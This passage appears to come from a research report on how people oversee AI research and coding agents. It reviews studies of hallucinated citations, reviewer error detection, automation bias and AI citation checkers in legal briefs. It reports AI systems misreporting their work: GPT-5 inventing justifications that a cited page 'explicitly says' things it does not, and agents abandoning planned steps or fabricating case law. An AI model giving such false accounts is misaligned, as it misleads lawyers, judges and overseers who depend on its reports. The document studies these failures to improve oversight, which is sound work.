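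The 84.7% figure doesn't mean that the other components were reliable. When Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from each component separately, they found mistakes in 70.8% of the researcher's and 30.9% of the orchestrator's. Many of the researcher's mistakes may never have reached the final report. The tracing method also starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first component it finds at fault, so if both components introduced mistakes into the same sentence, it attributed the fault to the orchestrator.

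Errors that started earlier could be particularly hard to spot. In one case, a searcher invented a commitment by the US Space Force to share tracking data with civilian users. The researcher and the orchestrator repeated it accurately, with links to real articles that didn't contain it. In another, a researcher invented commands for Google's cloud software. The orchestrator summarised them in vaguer terms, which hid the invention but kept the citation. A lawyer who compared a memo only with the agent's notes would miss both kinds of error, and would have to open the original source to find them.

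Components that condensed one document at a time had the lowest error rates, from 0.9% to 14.9%. The AI-Q searcher's summaries, which combined several documents, had mistakes in 62.0% of sampled sentences. This suggests that a legal agent should summarise cases separately and keep the original passages available to the component that writes the memo.

Hirsch and colleagues tried something similar by giving AI-Q's orchestrator the original excerpts instead of the researcher's notes. In a separate test, they told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. Each change raised the share of supported sentences by about five percentage points, from 64.5% to just under 70%, without a noticeable loss of quality. Each of these figures had a standard error of between three and four points, so chance could account for some of the gain.

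The diagnosis is also approximate. It covers 20 questions, and the AI judge that made the classifications matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences. The weakest system, TrajectoryKit, ran on a small model, and 95% of the errors in its final reports were hallucinations. The researchers suspect that the model matters more than how the agents divide the work, but they didn't test the same system with different models.

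### Support and coverage

A memo can support every claim it makes and still cite too little. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, therefore measured two things separately. The first is citation support:

*support = supported cited claims / all cited claims*

The second is coverage of the evidence that the agent should have cited:

*coverage = |C ∩ G| / |G|*

*C* is the set of sources the agent cited, *G* is the set it should have cited, and *C ∩ G* is the set of sources in both. Suppose a non-compete memo makes ten cited claims and the sources support nine of them, so its support is 0.9. If the memo cited only two of the five authorities a complete answer needed, its coverage is 0.4. Chaganti multiplies the two scores to get a combined score, here 0.36.

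The study used a small model that runs on a laptop. For each of 63 research papers, the model received the title and abstract as a question and wrote a brief with citations. The sources cited in each paper served as *G*. Chaganti varied how much of each source the model could see, from the first 400 characters to the first 1,500.

With more text, support rose from 0.45 to 0.58, but coverage stayed at about 0.40. A second formula explains why:

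*coverage = share of G that the search found × share of those sources that the model cited*

The search found only 43% of the right sources. The model cited more than 90% of what the search found, so coverage could hardly exceed 0.40 however much of each source the model read. When Chaganti supplied the right sources directly, coverage rose to about 0.60, but support at 1,500 characters did not change. Reading more of each source improved support, but improving coverage would require better search.

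Automatic repairs can make a brief look cleaner to a lawyer while removing relevant authorities. In a test with shorter briefs, software removed claims that their citations didn't support. Support rose from 0.44 to 0.69, but coverage of the relevant authorities fell from 0.39 to 0.27 because the software removed the citations along with the claims.

The study tested one small model with one random seed, so stronger agents should score differently. An AI judge assessed whether the cited sources supported the claims, and no one checked its decisions against human labels. The original papers' reference lists are also an imperfect standard, since they may omit useful papers or include unnecessary ones. A law firm has no such list for a new legal question, so it can measure coverage only on past matters where experienced lawyers have identified the relevant authorities.

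### What to show the reviewer

The reviewer should see the passage beside each claim, with enough surrounding text to show any qualifier, such as "Except as provided in this chapter". The passage should come from the original document, not another agent's summary. If it supports only part of the claim, the software can search the rest of the document for a better quotation, as Zhang and colleagues did.

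The software should mark each unsupported claim and say why it is unsupported, because the remedy depends on the reason. If the agent dropped a citation, the software may be able to restore it from the log. If the agent found no source, someone needs to do more research or remove the claim. If the cited passage contradicts the claim, the conclusion may have to change. Deleting such claims automatically would hide these differences and could remove a point that the client needs. An AI judge can suggest the marks, but it will make mistakes, so an unmarked claim should not be labelled "verified" or similar.

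Conflicting evidence should have its own list, because a passage chosen to support a claim is unlikely to mention the arguments against it. MS-Agent, one of the systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, already records a description of each conflict between sources and how the system resolved it. The non-compete memo could similarly list the competing interpretations of section 16600.5.

Searching separately for evidence for and against each claim could help fill the list. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave agents the evidence from such searches and asked them to revise their reports, scores on an expert-written marking scheme rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5. These gains were at least as large as those from providing the full documents, although the evidence was about a tenth to a fifth as long. The same selection could help a lawyer with limited time.

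The display should also list searches that returned nothing useful, relevant documents the agent retrieved but didn't cite, and questions for which it found no source. In the non-compete memo, one entry might read "Sale-of-business exception: no information found on whether the employee sold a company to the employer."

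## What reviewers catch and miss

An entry such as "Sale-of-business exception: no information found" helps only if the lawyer reads it, sees why it matters and asks the client. Accepting an AI output that is wrong is known as overreliance. One cause is automation bias, which overseers should be aware of under the EU's AI Act. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Many said they checked AI output, for example against other online sources. Experiments with known errors give a better idea of how often such checks work.

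### Three displays for a web agent

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, the web agent whose controls are described earlier. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. Several of the researchers were also developers of Magentic-UI.

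In the first study, participants used the ordinary trace, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them reached the right answer. Two participants noticed that the agent had also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

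Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays:

- Flowchart: the agent's main actions in order, joined by arrows, with a screenshot behind each important step.
- Citation: a short written answer with reasons, in which underlined phrases open the supporting screenshots.
- Specification: a checklist of requirements that the answer must meet, followed by the assumptions the agent made, such as that a family buying museum membership doesn't want guest passes.

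In the second study, participants judged finished answers, two wrong and one right for each display. They could still open the full trace.

| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The figures for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each display had its own set of questions, so Specification may have had the easier ones. Its users also spent about two minutes longer on each task, which could have helped.

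Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still get one step wrong, for example by looking for exceptions in the wrong state's statutes. The Flowchart emphasised the plan and left out much of the detail where errors occurred. Removing the process didn't work well either, because people using Specification felt lost without it and went back to the full trace more often than the others.

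For the third study, the researchers therefore linked the requirements and assumptions directly to the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

Participants made 35 correct judgements out of 48 (72.9%) with the old display and 37 (77.1%) with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the improvement came entirely from right answers. They rejected two of those with the old display and none with the new one. Participants who did find an error took about 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one.

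The new display also made people more confident when they missed an error, raising their average confidence from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. The effect size, roughly the difference between the averages divided by the spread of the scores, was 0.85. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true increase could be tiny or very large. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 22 missed errors as independent although they came from only 12 people. For overall accuracy, the interval ran from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display could be either harmful or quite helpful.

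Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks on the requirements checklist contributed to the false confidence. They had prepared the checklist by hand and ticked each requirement that the trace recorded as met, even if the agent hadn't met it.

### Silent errors and visible failures

Programmers can check an agent's work by running tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it was wrong and failed the automated checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two it contained a silent error, which the checks didn't detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

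The reviewers readily identified the visible failures, as one would expect, since they couldn't move on until the checks passed. But they fixed only 28 of 71 silent errors (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the error unfixed, they rated their confidence in the final code at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the reviewers did more than the required checks, but often their extra checks couldn't have revealed the fault. One task was to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would, because the program would return $50 instead of zero.

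In 23 cases, participants made only generic checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its code. In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the fault, but in five of these they didn't recognise what the evidence meant, and in another four they recognised the fault but failed to fix it. A lawyer could also make only generic checks, by confirming that section 16600 exists, is current and matches the quotation in the memo. All three checks would pass, but none could reveal that the employee had sold a business to the employer.

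Reviewers who knew the subject better fixed more of the silent errors. Python beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate of 39% partly reflects which errors the researchers chose to plant.

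Users can also miss visible failures when nothing forces them to respond. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 14 of 31 users encountered at least one operational error, such as the agent being blocked. Many who watched OpenAI's Operator control a computer didn't notice errors when they happened.

### Missing steps in the reasoning

Readers of an agent's written reasoning have a similar problem with omissions. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 online workers one example each of an AI judging whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. Each example had an image, a short description, the AI's verdict and its reasoning. The researchers had altered some of the reasoning by removing an important step, introducing a contradiction or adding an invented detail. They then asked the workers whether the reasoning contained an error.

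| Reasoning shown | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Suppose that 20 of every 100 explanations leave out something important and the other 80 are sound. At these rates, readers would flag about eight of the 20 and wrongly flag about 12 of the 80. They would pass about 80 explanations, of which about 12 (15%) would still leave out something important, compared with 20% before review.

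People who missed an error trusted the AI almost as much as those who saw sound reasoning, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23 out of seven. Confident wording also made readers less likely to report errors (40.5% of cases, compared with 50.4% for cautious wording). These percentages appear to include cases where the explanation was sound, so fewer false alarms may explain part of the difference.

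Omissions were also the most common flaw in reasoning that Park and colleagues collected from six AI models. When the researchers told another model specifically to look for missing steps, it found 90% of them but also flagged half of the sound explanations. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. AI reviewers together caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

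When reading a moral judgement, a reader may accept a missing step because it seems too obvious to mention, but in legal research an exception to a statute is rarely obvious. Lawyers might therefore do better than Park's participants if they know the exceptions, and worse if they don't.

### Six ways to lay out the reasoning

A clearer layout might make errors easier to find. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested this with 50 people recruited through university classes. Participants reviewed answers to arithmetic, logic and general knowledge problems. The answers were shown in six formats, and some contained one planted error.

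| Format | Found the planted error | False alarms on correct reasoning | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Reusable template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

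The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was one of the worst for finding errors. Vendors who choose a display based on customers' stated preferences could therefore make review less effective.

The exact rates are less reliable. Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so every percentage comes from fewer than 50 judgements. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could have found errors by comparing the versions with and without them. Most importantly, the reasoning averaged about four steps, and the planted errors were wrong calculations or false premises, not omissions. The 95.5% shows that people can find a wrong line in a short list, which is much easier than noticing that a search is missing from hundreds of tool calls. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described long reasoning as repetitive and hard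 to follow, and concentrated on different parts of it.

A summary doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured how many of the answers that people accepted were wrong:

*false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct*

The rate was 41.9% when people saw the full reasoning and 43.6% when they saw a summary. Both rates depend on how many wrong answers the researchers included, but the comparison suggests that the summary didn't make people more discerning. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier experiments which found that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when the support is weak.

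### How developers decide what to read

People who use agents every day have to ration their attention. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed the result, they relied on four shortcuts:

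- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject.

The first two are risky because coding agents abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, and Dissanayake's participants missed most of the errors that passed the tests. Trusting the agent on an unfamiliar subject is worse, because the reviewer is least able to notice a mistake there. One developer described accepting code that used an unfamiliar library: "I never used it, so yes you are right!" Another felt more confident when two different agents agreed, although both could have made the same mistake.

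Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, and some are reasonable for small tasks or prototypes. Developers also reviewed code more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that other teams would depend on, because colleagues would expect an explanation of how it worked.

Several developers found the agent's code harder to review than their own. One spent a long time on a change as small as a font size because, in effect, someone else had written the program. The developers also had to review the code again after each correction, in case the agent had changed something else. A lawyer who asks an agent to fix one paragraph of a memo would have to recheck the other paragraphs for the same reason.

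### Does using agents erode the skill to supervise them?

Developers who write less code may become worse at reviewing it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this kind of problem as an irony of automation. As a machine takes over the routine work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening, and so is less prepared for the unusual failures that still require a person to step in.

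Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". When agents take over the searching, comparing and doubting that build judgement, experienced people lose practice and beginners may never acquire the skill. Reviewers also become passive and approve work too easily. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success when training the next model, it may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed work that reviewers check even less carefully.

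The argument combines a claim about attention with a claim about skill. Approval fatigue and the developers' shortcuts support the claim about attention, although the interviews aren't independent support, since Passi co-wrote both papers and the argument draws on them. The claim about skill needs a different kind of evidence. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the effect to measure, which in simplified form is:

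*skill effect = unaided performance after using AI − unaided performance if the person had never used it*

A negative result would mean that AI use had reduced the person's skill. No one can observe the same person both with and without a history of AI use, so researchers need a comparable group that has never used AI.

The best-known field study lacks such a group. It followed experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Before their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study included only 19 doctors, and it didn't report how long they spent looking for growths. Two related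 measures, including the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. The drop is a reason for concern, but it could have causes other than lost skill.

Evidence that AI can stop beginners from learning is somewhat stronger. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI assistance understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used the AI passively. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was no longer available. People who ask for help may be weaker to begin with, so the researchers also estimated each person's initial ability. Participants who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more.

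Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to follow and authorise. They also cite developers' accounts of losing focus and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither shows that experienced reviewers catch fewer errors than they used to.

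A stronger reply is that a person's unaided skill may not matter if the person and the AI do better work together. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that they often do, and that research on earlier technologies generally counts against the fear of skill loss. This is a good answer for someone who uses AI to draft a contract or find a growth, but it is less convincing for a reviewer, who needs to be able to disagree with the AI when it is wrong.

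AI can also build skill. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues in which AI tutoring outperformed in-class active learning. But a tutor makes the student do the thinking, while most agents are designed to do the work for the user. The evidence so far supports keeping beginners involved in the underlying work, but it is still uncertain whether experienced professionals lose their skill.

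*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a study of how a checking tool affects teams' unaided performance. Teams would start using the tool at different times, in random order, and researchers would test them without it on comparable cases over time. By comparing teams that have the tool with teams that don't yet have it, the researchers could separate its effect from other changes.

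### What the remedies achieve

Participants in the Magentic-UI studies liked seeing the agent's assumptions listed, and some used the list to find errors. The display that combined assumptions with a checklist made them faster but didn't help them catch more errors. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports similar results for a spreadsheet agent that explained its steps. Its 16 participants found an average of 2.12 problems per session with that agent and 1.75 with an ordinary one, but their success rates were about the same, at 53% and 50%.

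People may also ignore the assumptions that matter. In *MUSE* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, unverified assumptions about how the data was organised accounted for 56% of the agents' mistakes. Participants paid less attention to warnings about the agent's interpretation than to other warnings, revising only two and querying one. A list of assumptions is still useful because it is quick to read, but the software should start with those that could change the conclusion. For the non-compete memo, those are the assumptions about where the employee works and whether they sold a business to the employer.

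**Forming a view before seeing the answer.** Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's answer, so that it doesn't anchor their judgement. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people stop and think. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which such steps reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But in a study of 373 people, three versions failed to reduce bias in decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The most effective versions can also be the most frustrating, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

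Of the four remedies, this one has the best experimental support, though most of the evidence comes from studies of single decisions rather than long agent tasks. Before reading the memo, a lawyer could spend five minutes writing down which state's law probably applies and which exceptions to expect. That would avoid the wasted effort of researching the whole question first, and would give the lawyer a separate list for spotting omissions. A related approach is to show the reviewer arguments for and against an answer. Among the explanations tested in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, this kind produced the lowest rate of false trust.

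**Planting errors.** An organisation can add known errors to an agent's work and count how many its reviewers catch. This measures recall, the share of real errors that a check flags, but an accurate measurement needs many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 6 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their true recall is about 26% to 88%. If they catch 60 out of 100, it is about 50% to 70%. A firm would therefore learn more by pooling a team's results than by ranking individuals on a handful of tests.

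Planted errors may also make people more careful. Dissanayake's participants fixed 27.8% of the silent errors in the first half of the study and 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their solutions had performed. They were no more likely to check the code, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results better. The study had no group without feedback, so practice could explain some of the gain.

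The effect may also wear off quickly. When a silent error came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 errors. When they completed one correct task in between, they fixed one of 11. The second group had only six people, so this finding is tentative. If it holds up, an occasional test would do little to keep reviewers attentive for the rest of the week.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results. In professional work, the software must also remove every planted error before anyone acts on the document. Planting the errors in copies of completed cases would avoid the risk of someone acting on one.

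**Rotation.** Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI, but they report no measured effect on how many errors reviewers catch. In Wu's logic puzzles, people who reasoned for themselves improved more, which indirectly supports regular work without AI. Working without AI lowers output in the meantime, as *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) points out for workers who perform worse than the AI. Moving a reviewer to an unfamiliar kind of case could also make them worse at spotting errors there, so a law firm would do better to have its employment lawyers research some employment questions unaided than to rotate them into tax.

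### From coding tasks to professional work

Most participants in these studies were technology workers, students or online workers. Lawyers and physicians have some advantages over them. They know their field, and the results from Python programmers suggest that this helps a great deal. They are also answerable for real consequences, whereas one of Dissanayake's participants admitted putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

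Professional work is also harder to review. Participants in the final Magentic-UI study could often answer the question themselves in a browser within a few minutes, but repeating a legal agent's research could take hours. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. If a memo has well-chosen quotations, checking its individual claims may take less effort than researching them, but checking whether it omits anything probably does not.

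The studies also contained far more errors than a professional would expect from a good agent. Half of the answers in the final Magentic-UI study were wrong, as were two-thirds of the coding agent's first attempts. Participants therefore had more reason to stay alert than they would in ordinary work, as did players of the browser game about dangerous commands.

Experts don't always use AI well, either. *Managing the Human Fallback* cites a review of experiments in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two working alone. It also cites a randomised trial in which access to a language model didn't improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model performed well by itself.

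The detection rates above are therefore poor predictions for any particular profession. The weak link between reviewers' confidence and their accuracy is more likely to carry over, and so is their difficulty with omissions, because it appeared among different kinds of reviewers and tasks. A law firm could measure its own rates by giving its lawyers memos from closed cases, some with known errors, and comparing how many errors they catch when they can see the trace and when they can't.

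## Law: checking authorities before filing

Suppose the non-compete dispute goes to court and the company's lawyer has an agent draft the brief. Filing the brief tells the court that every authority in it supports the point it is cited for. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, bases the lawyer's duty to check this on two of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, 1.1 on competence and 3.3 on candour to the court. A wrong citation in an internal memo may waste a few hours, but in a brief it can mislead a judge and get the lawyer fined.

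### What a database lookup can check

A US case citation, such as *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), begins with the names of the parties. The decision is in volume 997 of F.2d, which is a reporter, or series of published decisions. It starts on page 762, and the passage that supports the point is on page 767. The court and the year are in brackets.

These details have to agree with each other. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of a citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348. There is a case at that address, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

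| What the lawyer must verify | What a database lookup contributes | What else the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists under that name | An answer, if the database holds the case | A second source if the lookup finds nothing |
| The quotation is exact | The opinion's text, which software can search for the quoted words | A look at the surrounding sentences |
| The cited page supports the point | The page, if the copy has page numbers | A careful read |
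| The decision is still good law | Nothing | A citator, and a read of the later cases it lists |

Free Law Project, a US non-profit, runs a free citation lookup on CourtListener, its database of court opinions. Hicks (2026), writing for the organisation in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that the developer version compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million on record. The lookup doesn't test whether a case supports the point it is cited for. Most citators require a paid subscription, but Free Law Project is building a free one.

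In the trademark case *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, opposing counsel found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. Checking that each cited case exists could have caught the 13 fake citations, but not the invented quotations.

A quotation check is also easy to defeat, even by accident, because software has no exact words to search for once the quotation marks are removed. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which a lawyer used AI to revise a brief and the other side complained of fabricated quotations. The lawyer's corrected version dropped the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

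### How common the errors are

The best-known fake citations appeared in *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. A database that Hicks cites has since recorded more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide about material that AI made up. Most concern people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote in February that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

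Big firms make these mistakes too. Agar-Ward reports in *SRA warns over AI misuse following rise in blunders* that Pinsent Masons cited an insolvency rule that didn't exist, after a junior lawyer relied on AI research. Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York judge for a similar error. These counts and cases include only errors that someone noticed, so they don't show what share of filings contain false authorities.

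Citation errors have not fallen steadily as models have improved. Liu and colleagues had eight versions of ChatGPT draft the same 92 legal documents, then checked whether each cited case existed under the name given. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 versions failed this check. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which gives a lawyer more to check.

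Commercial legal research tools also hallucinate, even though they search real legal databases. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford study that first appeared in 2024, Magesh, Ho and colleagues found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Their definition included answers that cited a real source for a claim it didn't support. The vendors have since changed their products, so those rates are out of date.

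The testing company Vals AI published a later comparison in October 2025, but LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so it can't be used to measure how much the same products have improved. Buyers therefore lack a recent independent figure for two of the largest vendors.

Newer tests cover errors that are harder to see. Hicks describes a benchmark of AI-written briefs from Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. These models also conceded points the client didn't need to give up and dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A citation checker can't detect a dropped argument because there is no citation to check.

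### Asking a model whether the page fits

A model that reads the cited page might catch errors that a lookup misses. Verma tested this with 14 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs. Each model received a passage with one citation marked, plus the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page. It had to decide whether the citation was on point and explain why.

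Verma made errors of increasing difficulty by altering real citations. The ranges below run from the worst configuration to the best.

| Altered citation | Errors caught in court opinions | Errors caught in briefs |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| A different case cited in the same document | 74–93% | Not tested |
| The right case, but the wrong page | 37–61% | 52–83% |

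The models were good at detecting when a cited page was on the wrong topic, but much worse at detecting when a page on the right topic didn't support the point. In one example, an opinion quoted the principle that courts must analyse statements in context, and cited page 364 of a case about a Trump casino in Atlantic City. Verma changed the page to 371, which describes competition among the city's casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation, and its output stated that the page "explicitly says" something about context, although the page contains no such statement.

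GPT-5 invented a justification of this kind for about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed. A lawyer who read the explanation instead of the page could trust a bad citation more than if they had used no checker.

Many of these errors can be caught without a language model. In 92% of the missed errors that involved a quotation, the quoted words were not on the cited page, so an ordinary text search would have flagged them. A text search would also flag some correct quotations, such as those that run on to the next page, but unlike a language model, it can't generate a false justification for accepting a bad one.

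The true detection rates may be slightly higher than Verma's figures, because some altered pages may still have supported the point. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with the intended answers 84% to 88% of the time. The models tested were also older than the best now available. The test covered only cases, which is a bigger limitation for the non-compete brief because that brief would rely heavily on statutes.

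### How many flags are real errors

High recall doesn't guarantee that a checker's flags are worth reading. The share of flags that are real errors, called precision, also depends on the false positive rate, which is the share of sound citations that the checker wrongly flags, and on how common errors are:

*precision = (recall × e) / (recall × e + false positive rate × (1 − e))*

Suppose a brief has 100 citations and five give the wrong page, so *e*, the share of citations that are wrong, is 5%. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning had a recall of 82.0% for wrong pages in briefs and a false positive rate of 14.4%. At those rates, it would catch about four of the five errors but also flag about 14 of the 95 correct citations, so only about 23% of its flags would be real errors.

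The checker's precision falls as the drafting improves. If one citation in 100 were wrong, the checker would flag about 14 sound ones, and only about one flag in 18 would mark a real error. A lawyer who had dismissed 17 flags in a row might well dismiss the next, much as users grow tired of approving an agent's commands.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt, telling the models to look for the quoted words on the page and not to accept a page merely because it covered the same topic. For the same imaginary brief, two of the models would produce the following results.

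| Model and prompt | Wrong pages caught, out of 5 | Sound citations flagged, out of 95 | Flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, standard | 4.1 | 13.7 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, stricter | 4.5 | 20.0 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 2.7 | 5.1 | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter | 3.9 | 6.7 | 36% |

For GPT-5.4, the stricter prompt added about six false flags and caught less than one extra error. Verma concludes that such prompts make models more likely to flag any citation, without making them better at telling good citations from bad. Claude Opus 4.6 was a partial exception on briefs, where it caught many more wrong pages with few extra false flags but still missed more than one in five.

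Some of the "false" flags may be correct, because Verma treated the original citations as sound and lawyers made citation errors before they had AI. When Liu and colleagues checked their own agent's apparent false alarms, they found more than ten real errors in briefs filed before 2022, including a volume number given as 216 instead of 276.

How much a false flag matters depends on how the lawyer uses the checker. Opening only the 18 flagged pages saves a lot of reading, but the lawyer will probably file a brief with one wrong page among the other 82. A lawyer who reads all 100 pages anyway spends little extra time rechecking the 14 flagged by mistake, and may find the error the model missed.

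### When the checker has to find the case

Verma gave each model the text it needed, but in practice a checker has to find the case first. To test this, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 from federal appellate briefs and planted errors in half of those. The other 300 were AI models' statements of what a case had decided, and most were wrong. An agent could search CourtListener and the web, open opinions and take up to 30 steps per text. It kept a list of every citation, quotation and legal claim, and marked each one as correct, hallucinated or pending.

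With GPT-5, the agent found 84.4% of the errors (its recall), compared with 58.2% when the model worked without the agent's tools. The agent's precision was 40.8%. Liu and colleagues combine precision and recall into an F1 score, the measure used earlier to grade AI judges of citations. For the agent with GPT-5, this is (2 × 0.408 × 0.844) / (0.408 + 0.844), or 55.0%.

Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, had a higher F1 score, 68.8%, because 76.1% of its flags were right (precision), although it found only 62.8% of the errors (recall). A lawyer might still prefer the GPT-5 agent, because overlooking a fake case can do far more damage than an unnecessary check, whereas F1 gives precision and recall equal weight.

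The two agents' recall varied widely by type of error.

| Type of error | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case doesn't exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name doesn't match the citation | 100% | 83.8% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Case misrepresented | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |

The 3.6% figure has a published margin of error of 14 points either way, which would allow a negative rate, so it should be read with caution. But none of the six systems tested could reliably detect wrong pages.

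Closed databases are part of the reason. US court opinions are in the public domain, but their official page numbers often come from commercial publishers, and free copies may lack them. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. In one test, GPT-5 confirmed that two quotations came from the Supreme Court's decision in *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*. Because its copy had no page numbers, GPT-5 left the page reference as pending, which is more useful to a lawyer than a guess that the reference was right or wrong.

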